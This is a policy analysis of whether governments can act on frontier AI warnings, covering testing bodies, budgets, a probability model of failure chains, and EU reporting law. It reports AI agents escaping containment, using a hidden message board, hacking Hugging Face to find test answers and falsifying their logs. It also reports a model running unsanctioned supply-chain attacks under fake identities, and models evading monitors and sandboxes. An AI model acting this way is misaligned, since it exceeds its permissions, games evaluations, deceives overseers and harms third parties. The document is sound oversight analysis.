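# Dependence of AI Risk Measures on Functioning Regulators and Political Will

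## The premise that governments can and will act

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Researchers, officials and many people inside those companies worry that criminals or hostile states might use the models to break into computer networks or design weapons, and that a model might pursue goals nobody gave it and resist correction. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test such models and have passed the first laws on them. Researchers have proposed further measures, from mandatory accident reports to an emergency halt in development. Nearly all of these measures require a government to act, whether by ordering a change after reading a report, refusing a licence or sending inspectors.

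The government-action premise is the assumption that a state will be able and willing to act on a warning about AI, in time and with lasting effect. Ability means having staff, money, computing power, access to the models, and the legal powers to use them. Willingness means that people in office will spend time and political support on acting, even against a powerful company's wishes.

A proposal can assume that governments can and will act without mentioning them. For example, "Developers must report serious incidents" leaves open who receives the reports, whether the recipient can tell a serious incident from a trivial one, and what the recipient is allowed to do next.

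Some proposals are explicit that they depend on governments acting. In *AI 2040*, a policy scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit, superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 without "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments". One reader still replied that the politics needed more elaborate treatment, or at least a list of the assumptions the plan relies on.

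### Where four common measures need a state

| Measure | The developer's part | The state's part | If the state does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Notices a dangerous event and reports it | Checks the report, asks for more, orders a fix, punishes firms that stay silent | Reports pile up unread |
| Pre-release testing | Hands over a model before launch | Runs or checks the tests, then delays or blocks a model that fails | The developer decides whether to launch |
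| Licensing | Applies for permission to train or release a model | Sets conditions, refuses or revokes licences, finds firms that train without one | Applications stall, or unlicensed work goes ahead |
| Emergency pause | Stops training or switches a model off | Issues the order, checks that data centres obey it, decides when to lift it | Work continues |

The premise is easiest to overlook with testing. Nobody learns whether the state would block a launch until a model tests badly and its developer wants to launch it without fixing the problems.

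Unlike the other measures, licensing legally prevents a company from proceeding until the regulator acts, whereas a company subject only to reporting rules can carry on if the regulator does nothing. But an overworked licensing office comes under pressure to approve applications without proper review, and someone still has to find companies that never applied. An emergency pause requires the most from the state, which has to judge the danger, use its powers and check compliance within days or weeks. If rivals abroad keep training, other states also have to impose and enforce a pause.

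### The public bodies and laws

The US testing body is CAISSI, a centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and it later took its present name. It tests models that developers agree to share.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models and publishes research on them, but it has no power to block their release.

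The European Union has gone further in law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI according to the risk it poses. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission supervises these developers through its AI Office. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these requirements by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering developers to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines.

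California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Developers do not need a licence under the act, and it gives officials no power to hold back a release.

Two federal arrangements from 2026 are voluntary. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set up a partly classified review of frontier models before release. The White House accord of 29 September, signed by President Trump and six AI executives, covers internal controls and outside audits. A developer can decline the review or withdraw from the accord without breaking the law.

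### A chain of conditions

For any of these arrangements to reduce a danger, seven things have to go right, roughly in this order.

1. The warning reaches the state. When it doesn't, officials stay calm for a bad reason, and nothing in public view shows that anything has gone wrong.
2. Officials understand the warning. A mistake here can run either way, towards false comfort or towards a crackdown on a harmless model.
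3. The law lets them act. Without legal authority, officials who know about a danger can only ask the company for a favour.
4. They are free to act against the company's interest. The usual name for the failure is regulatory capture, the steering of public regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry. It is hard to spot, because a captured decision looks from outside like an ordinary judgement on the merits.
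5. They choose to act. This is political will, and its absence is often quite open: a minister or president declines, and voters can see who did.
6. They act in time. An order to withdraw a model achieves little once strangers have copied it.
7. The action lasts. A later government can repeal a law, a court can strike it down, and a treaty partner can walk away.

These failures need different repairs. A reporting law gets warnings to officials, but it doesn't make an unwilling legislature listen to them. More testers help a state that misreads its evidence, but a state with good evidence and no legal powers needs a statute. An early failure also hides later ones, because a government that never receives a warning can't find out whether its law works. Better reporting may therefore do little at first except expose the next weakness.

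*AI 2040* contains fictional examples of a government completing only part of the chain. The scenario recommends Plan A, a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, but it also describes several worse paths, which Hamamoto (2026) summarises in *What Is AI 2040?*. In Plan D, "Race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence), companies brief the executive branch and outside auditors, but the president has promised light regulation and the race continues. In Plan C, the president promises strong regulation and the leading company grudgingly pauses. Development resumes after competitors catch up and the companies argue that they can spend a fifth of their computing power on safety and still stay ahead of China.

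Plan S, an indefinite worldwide halt, gets through the first six links and fails at the seventh. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for the plan but expects even a well-run halt to collapse into another race within a decade or so. Because AI capabilities would have been frozen, safety researchers would have had less to work with, and the new race would start with less safety progress than under Plan A. These scenarios were written to make an argument, so they are not evidence of how real governments behave, but they do show that "the government will act" is too broad a claim to accept or reject as a whole.

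### The arithmetic of the chain

Suppose that a measure has five links left to get through, because the warning has already arrived and the law is already in place. Suppose too that each link holds with probability 0.8, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Each link looks reliable on its own, but the measure still fails two times out of three. If all seven links have a probability of 0.8, the measure's chance of success drops to 0.21. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities for AI, and they will differ by country and measure.

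The figure of 0.33 assumes that each link has a 0.8 chance of holding "given that the earlier ones have held". This condition matters because links often fail together, since several can share a cause. A government close to the industry, for example, may cut the testing budget, appoint a pliant regulator and oppose new powers in the same year. If 0.8 were instead each link's chance of holding taken by itself, and the five links always held or failed together, the chance of success would be 0.8 rather than 0.33.

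A middle case is more realistic. Say that politics is favourable with probability 0.7, and that each link then holds with probability 0.95. In unfavourable times, each link holds with probability 0.45. Averaged over both situations, each link still holds 80% of the time. The chance that all five hold is

0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.55.

That is better than 0.33, but success now depends almost entirely on political conditions, with a chance of about 0.77 when they are favourable and 0.02 when they are not. Backups also lose much of their value. Adding a second measure of the same kind that relies on the same government raises the chance that at least one works from 0.55 to about 0.68. If the second measure relied on an unrelated government with the same odds, the chance would be about 0.79. Anyone who treats three or four overlapping safeguards as independent when they all depend on one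 administration will overestimate the protection they give.

A given increase in probability helps most when it is made to the weakest link. If four links each hold with probability 0.9 and a fifth with probability 0.3, the whole chain holds with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.20. Raising a strong link from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts the total to 0.22, while raising the weak one from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts it to 0.26, which is three times the gain. Even if reformers made all four strong links perfect, the chain would still hold only 30% of the time. In general, a small improvement *d* in a link with probability *p* multiplies the total by 1 + *d*/*p*. This comparison ignores differences in how hard the improvements are to make, and hiring fifty testers may be far easier than persuading a parliament to act.

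A standing objection to this kind of reasoning is that it can make almost any plan look hopeless. Dividing a plan into enough steps, each with a modest chance of success, brings the overall probability close to zero, though people carry out complicated plans all the time. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi collected responses to *AI 2040* that touch on this problem. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, recalled first thinking that "too many low probability things have to go right for this to work out", but then decided that this showed how hard the problem is and that the plan was still the best one available. thezvi adds that every real sequence of events contains unlikely steps, and that a good plan should avoid relying on too many specific ones.

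Both points are fair. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer when there is only one route and each step either succeeds or fails completely. If a state can try again after failing, or if partial success is useful, the true odds are better than the product. A late order may still prevent the next accident, but a state gets no second try after an irreversible event, so the product is the better guide in that case.

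### What more effort might buy

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, has estimated how much government action could reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from humans. In a post for Redwood Research, he compared plans involving different levels of effort. Plan D is roughly the present world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He tentatively put the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of 84%.

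He has since become less hopeful about Plan A. In his figures for *AI 2040*, the risk is about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D, a relative reduction of 58%.

His co-authors agree that Plan A is safer than Plan D but disagree widely about how much safer. According to Hamamoto, their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10%, from project director Daniel Kokotajlo, to Greenblatt's 55%. Under Plan A they range only from 70% to 81%. So they disagree much more about how bad the default is than about how well a serious effort would go. Moving from Plan D to Plan A reduces the risk by 26 percentage points on Greenblatt's revised numbers and by at least 60 on Kokotajlo's.

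Such estimates can show what informed people believe and which beliefs most affect their conclusions, but they are not measurements. There is no record of past AI takeovers to check them against, and Eli Lifland, who compiled the project's comparison, wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the precise values. The estimates also do not isolate the effect of political will. In Lifland's comparison, Plan A has about six years between AI that automates programming and AI able to seize control, and a million researcher-years of safety work, while Plan D has one year and 200 researcher-years. A government decision might secure the extra time and research, but the estimates assume that both are secured and used well.

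The figures are estimates of the risk if a plan goes ahead, not of the chance that it will. The five authors who gave odds put the chance of Plan A between 3% and 15%, and all five rated Plan D the most likely path. Greenblatt, quoted by thezvi, called Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for because weaker versions would still help.

Estimates of the risk under each plan should be combined with the probability that the plan holds. Suppose governments attempt Plan A, with an illustrative 0.33 probability that it holds, and otherwise fall back to Plan D. On Greenblatt's revised figures, the overall risk is 0.33 × 19% + 0.67 × 45%, or about 36%. Most of the promised benefit is lost, even assuming that a failed attempt leaves the world no worse off than no attempt.

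### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A real case for this chain arose in July 2026. AI agents running on OpenAI's models left the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools.) The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI later published.

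OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Two models took part in the break-in. An internal research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to the test, and several inferred that Hugging Face might have them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. The agents discussed tasks with one another on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

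They reached the open internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They went from a single machine to that level of access in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end" and that the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The disclosure did not identify OpenAI as the source. On 20 July, when OpenAI's part was still not public, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

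OpenAI's staff didn't know either. On 17 July they contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, but at first nobody connected the two events. They were linked on 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

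By then the company had missed a series of signs, which its technical report sets out.

- In mid-May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in a shared internal service. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using this message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
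- Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the shared service offline. Responders found the next day that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, and they shut it down and tightened its settings. The leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.
- On 7 July the cybersecurity tests resumed. The agents were on the internet again the following day.

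Most of this account comes from OpenAI, whose conduct is in question, so it warrants caution. On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman avoided journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (2026), and the next day the company promised a report without giving a date. But the list of missed signs is unflattering to OpenAI, which concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face's disclosure independently supports the timing of the break-in and the finding that AI agents carried it out. OpenAI also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

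Eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the disclosure on 21 July. For nearly all of that time, a government could have learned of the danger only from OpenAI. Whether any law required the company to disclose it, and what governments did once they knew, are separate questions. OpenAI already had several things that regulators struggle to get. It had complete access to its own models, employed specialists who could read the logs, and could stop a test without anyone's permission. On 27 June its staff had the alert and had traced it to the right evaluation, but they let the run continue.

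## Whether regulators have the technical capacity to judge frontier AI

Technical capacity is the staff, money, computing power and access that a public body needs to judge an AI model for itself. The body also needs enough time to finish testing before launch, so that the results can affect the decision to launch. A public body that received OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have had to understand it better than the company's own responders did, probably with fewer people and less access.

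Money, access to models and computing power rarely make up for one another. A regulator can't buy access to a model whose developer refuses to share it. A team with full access but little computing power will run a few short tests and may miss what longer ones would find. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can lead policymakers to underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

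Part of the expense comes from the number of runs needed to show that a dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose testers run a model *n* times and never see the behaviour. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 100 runs without the behaviour, the true rate could still be about 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 runs without the behaviour, and each run may take an agent hours. They must also assume that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

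### Testing a model and checking a company's claims

A regulator can test a model itself, or it can check what the developer reports about its own tests. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests cars itself. It puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls and publishes the data. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this practice with the voluntary arrangements for AI.

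Checking a company's claims takes less computing power than running tests, but requires more of the company's records. An official needs to know how many test runs the company made, which safeguards were on and which results it left out. The official also has to be able to recognize a badly designed test, which usually takes experience designing tests.

Being good at one of these jobs doesn't make a body good at the other. Testers who receive a finished model can measure how often it attacks a simulated target, but they can't tell from the model whether its developer properly isolates its own research agents. Pre-release testing of GPT-5.6 Sol could not have revealed the message board inside OpenAI's systems, because such testing examines the model and not the company's network. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accordingly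 treats access to models, independent verification of safety claims and control over developers' internal use of models as separate gaps in UK law.

### Budgets, staff and directors

CAISSI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about a quarter of the UK counterpart's current budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew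 a proposal to lift the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, lasted about three months, and his resignation became official on 20 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident the next day. The head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as its acting director. Because the centre has stopped publishing its research, outsiders can't easily tell how much good testing it still does.

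UK AISI is much better equipped. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. It also had priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and several of its senior people had led teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute, without saying how many years the money has to last. The institute kept testing and publishing while its leadership changed. It had an interim director in mid-2026, and by November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were its directors, as their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows.

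Unlike UK AISI, the European AI Office has a legal right to demand access to a model. Even with access, the Office still needs engineers who can design experiments on the model and enough computing power to run them.

Even the British budget looks small next to what developers can give away. The Treasury's October package included £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but that face value equals about three years of UK AISI's regular funding. Public bodies also have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as these firms. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* therefore recommends that Congress give a US testing agency permanent status and "well-compensated,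 nonpartisan technical experts".

### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's record is the best evidence that a state can judge frontier models. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos when Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. Within a week, the institute published an evaluation warning that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure previously thought secure.

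UK AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in more depth. Agents had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests in several earlier incidents, and the institute wanted to know whether the new model would do the same. Before the model's release, researchers gave it a cybersecurity evaluation and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people build on. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

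Astra carried out full attacks on projects outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The older GPT-5.5 never completed one on a smaller set of tests. In a typical run, Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit the code for human review. It sometimes submitted innocuous changes first, or used more invented accounts to support its code. When reviewers correctly pointed out a security problem, it sometimes disputed their findings.

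The model often asked for permission before attacking. The only answer it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that message as permission, even after noting that no human had written it.

The institute also tested a remedy on the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, telling the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This is a large effect for a few words of instruction, which a developer could add immediately. But even if the 49 runs are independent, the true rate with the clearer instruction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

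These percentages don't predict how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because the public version has its classifiers on and the scenarios put the model in situations where an attack might help it. UK AISI itself noted that Astra may also have recognised the simulation and acted differently because of it. If so, the results could overstate the danger, since a model may be more likely to attack when it has identified the setting as simulated and the attack as harmless.

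A different simulation, described by the software security company Socket in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, ranked the two models the other way round. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Both findings can be true, because a model can misbehave less often overall but more often in one kind of situation. Astra also drew more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials, despite its lower total. An official who saw only the overall flags could sincerely conclude that the new model was safer. Someone has to notice that the two tests measure different things and decide which is closer to the danger at issue.

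UK AISI had the staff to assess OpenAI's model, but the model was already public when the institute published its results and a 32-page technical report on 28 September. The institute had no power to delay the release or order OpenAI to change the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the public assessment differs from the company's.

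### Why the task is getting harder

UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether models could break into a well-defended system with no planted weaknesses. It was the institute's hardest exercise of its kind. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it with their cyber safeguards disabled. Once models can solve an exercise, it is of little use for measuring how much further the next ones can go, so the testers have to build another.

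A day later the institute published evidence of a more basic problem. Developers and testers commonly monitor an agent by having a second AI model review its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. The institute calls a system monitorable to the extent that such checks can catch undesirable behavior. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

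One of those properties is that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. Researchers gave models mathematics problems and stopped them from writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had solved only those that would take about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Reviewers have less to read when a model can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning.

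The researchers also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Monitoring still works, but with each new generation of models, regulators have less reason to accept a clean monitoring record as proof of good behaviour.

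Testing can also be dangerous. In August UK AISI reported that some of its own agents, which had internet access for a cybersecurity evaluation, had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing only around the end of September, after it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes, which several of its teams worked on with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. A testing body with an eighth of the funding would face the same hazards with far fewer engineers to contain them.

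At the end of November the institute's directors told the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). More staff would help a regulator apply existing methods but would not give it methods that have yet to be invented.

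### Relying on other people's expertise

Governments regulate many industries whose engineers outnumber and outearn the government's own, so a regulator may not need to match OpenAI's technical expertise. It could hire outside evaluators, borrow staff, or require developers to prove that their models are safe. Each of these can work to some extent, but each requires some technical skill inside the government.

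Requiring proof moves most of the burden to the company. If the law also lets the regulator refuse when the proof is weak, the regulator's ignorance no longer automatically favours release. But someone has to say in advance what would count as proof, or the company will choose the tests on which its model does well. Officials then have to read the raw records and rerun a sample of the experiments. John Nay and Troy Paredes propose something similar in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, with agencies' lawyers working side by side with AI engineers. Both work for an AI company, Norm Ai, and they are mainly interested in updating rules to make room for AI, but the same pairing would suit a regulator that has to decide whether a developer has proved its case.

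The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a regulator lacks technical expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying that the company's aircraft meet safety rules. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, and made it more powerful during development. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. The panel also recommended a review of whether the FAA office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers. The FAA had the legal power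 to ask about MCAS and far more experience with aircraft than any government has with frontier AI, but its engineers didn't know enough about the system to see that they should ask more.

Regulators have good reasons to hire outside specialist groups, which see models from several developers, can often pay more than a civil service, and can work for more than one government. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page report on how OpenAI's agents had behaved, which few public bodies could have written. But according to Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), they did it unpaid, without all the relevant files, and with $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. "We don't know how deep that hack went into OpenAI systems," he said. He worries that only people who can afford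 to run the models will be able to scrutinise them.

A government could fix much of this by paying the evaluators and compelling the company to open its files. The $400,000 alone would take 4% of CAISSI's annual budget, excluding salaries. The government would also need staff who can set the questions and notice when a file is missing. If two evaluators disagree, an official has to decide between them. Some tests are also hard to outsource. The British government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A state can give contractors security clearance, but it still needs officials who know which secrets matter to the test.

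Borrowed staff have already been useful at UK AISI, whose expertise came largely from industry and universities. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, suggested going further, perhaps by placing independent experts inside the companies, in a parliamentary exchange published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Those experts could have read the message board in May, but they would still need to report to somebody outside the company who could understand their findings, and a permanent team would have to keep the knowledge when they left. Governments need to build that team before an emergency, as UK AISI has been doing since 2023, because a government that starts recruiting after an accident will have to investigate it with the staff it already has.

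## Whether the law reaches dangerous events

Legal authority is a public body's power under the law to demand information, investigate, block, recall or punish. Without it, even a team of excellent engineers can only publish its findings and hope the developer acts on them, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra.

- The power to be told obliges a developer to report certain events without waiting for a question.
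- The power to investigate lets officials demand records, question staff and examine the systems involved.
- The power to stop lets them delay a release, withdraw a model or halt its use inside the company.
- The power to punish lets a regulator or court impose penalties afterwards.

A state can hold any of these powers without the others. It usually needs the power to be told before it can use the rest, since officials can't demand the records of an event they have never heard of. The table shows the law as of December 2026. "General law" means powers that exist for other purposes, such as those in computer-crime statutes.

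| | To be told | To investigate | To stop | To punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Fines |
| California | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | General law only | No | Civil penalties |
| New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | General law only | No | Civil penalties |
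| UK | No duty specific to AI models | UK AISI tests with the developer's consent | No | General law only |
| China | Registration of public services; general cyber-incident reports | Inspections, and details of training data and algorithms | Regulators can refuse registration or suspend a service | Fines and other sanctions |
| US federal | Voluntary | Voluntary testing; general law | Export controls can cut off foreign users | General law only |

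Only the EU and China can take a model off the market under rules written for AI. China's powers come mainly from its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services, which require providers whose services could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so if a Chinese company's agents escaped from an internal test, any duty to report would come from general cybersecurity rules.

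California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. This was one of the bill's most controversial provisions. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains such a shutdown requirement.

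### The European duty to report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the law and AI research group LawAI, shows that it was uncertain whether the company had a duty to do so. The report therefore does not necessarily show that the EU's rules worked.

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. They must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes.

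- Death or serious harm to someone's health. The agents hurt nobody.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure under EU law.
- A breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Nothing on the public record points to one serious enough.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

That leaves property. The agents ran commands on another company's servers and copied its private code, but they did not break any physical object. "Property" in this definition appears to mean physical things, and if so, OpenAI had nothing to report.

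The Act's definition of "serious incident" fits general-purpose models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems. The Act distinguishes an AI model, which is essentially a set of trained numbers, from an AI system, which is a working product built around a model. Legislators first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose, such as software for screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added a part on general-purpose models but kept a definition of "serious incident" that mentions only systems.

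The Commission has tried to close the gap by interpretation. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, has similar wording, and OpenAI has signed it. Neither document binds a court, but both matter because the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules and has said how it intends to read them.

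Even the wider reading leaves doubt about whether a breach is "related to the model" when the model attacks another company. LawAI argues that it is, partly because the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, which includes a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. That example is weak support, because a model that does this breaches only its developer's security. The Code supports LawAI's conclusion better, because it treats cyber offences by a model as a risk that developers must manage and requires a report when a model's involvement leads, even indirectly, to a serious breach.

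The breach also has to be serious. LawAI points out that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack, and that the agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some agents also falsified the transcripts of their own activity. These facts would give the Commission a strong case under its own guidelines, but a court could still prefer the narrower text.

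The other difficulty is that the Act applies only to models that a developer has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the damage. OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, on 9 July, a day after the agents reached the open internet and two days before they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Some lawyers argue that the exact date matters little, because a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development. LawAI reasons that once Sol's part made the incident reportable, a report would also have had to cover the prototype, since one that left out the main attacker would hardly provide the "relevant information".

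So the duty to report may have depended on the minor participant's involvement. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have credibly argued that EU law required no report. LawAI thinks even a broad reading of the Act might not cover a purely internal model, although such a model may be more capable than any on sale and run with fewer safeguards.

### What OpenAI did not report

In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public package registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported its June incident, a breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks doubts about the law may be part of the reason. The company may also have judged the RubyGems incident too minor to report, and a vague definition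 makes that judgement hard to challenge.

OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was also an easier test of the law than it looks. Hugging Face had published its account of the break-in four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. The AI Office could therefore have learned of the attack without OpenAI, though not who was behind it. A reporting law is most useful for an event that no victim has noticed or announced, and this law produced no report on RubyGems.

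Enforcement may improve this. The reporting duty dates from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The AI Office can now demand documents about an event even if it learns of the event from someone other than the provider. It can also amend its guidelines, and LawAI recommends that it explicitly make attacks by a model reportable, along with near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. Internal models are harder to cover, because guidelines can't extend the Act beyond what a court will accept.

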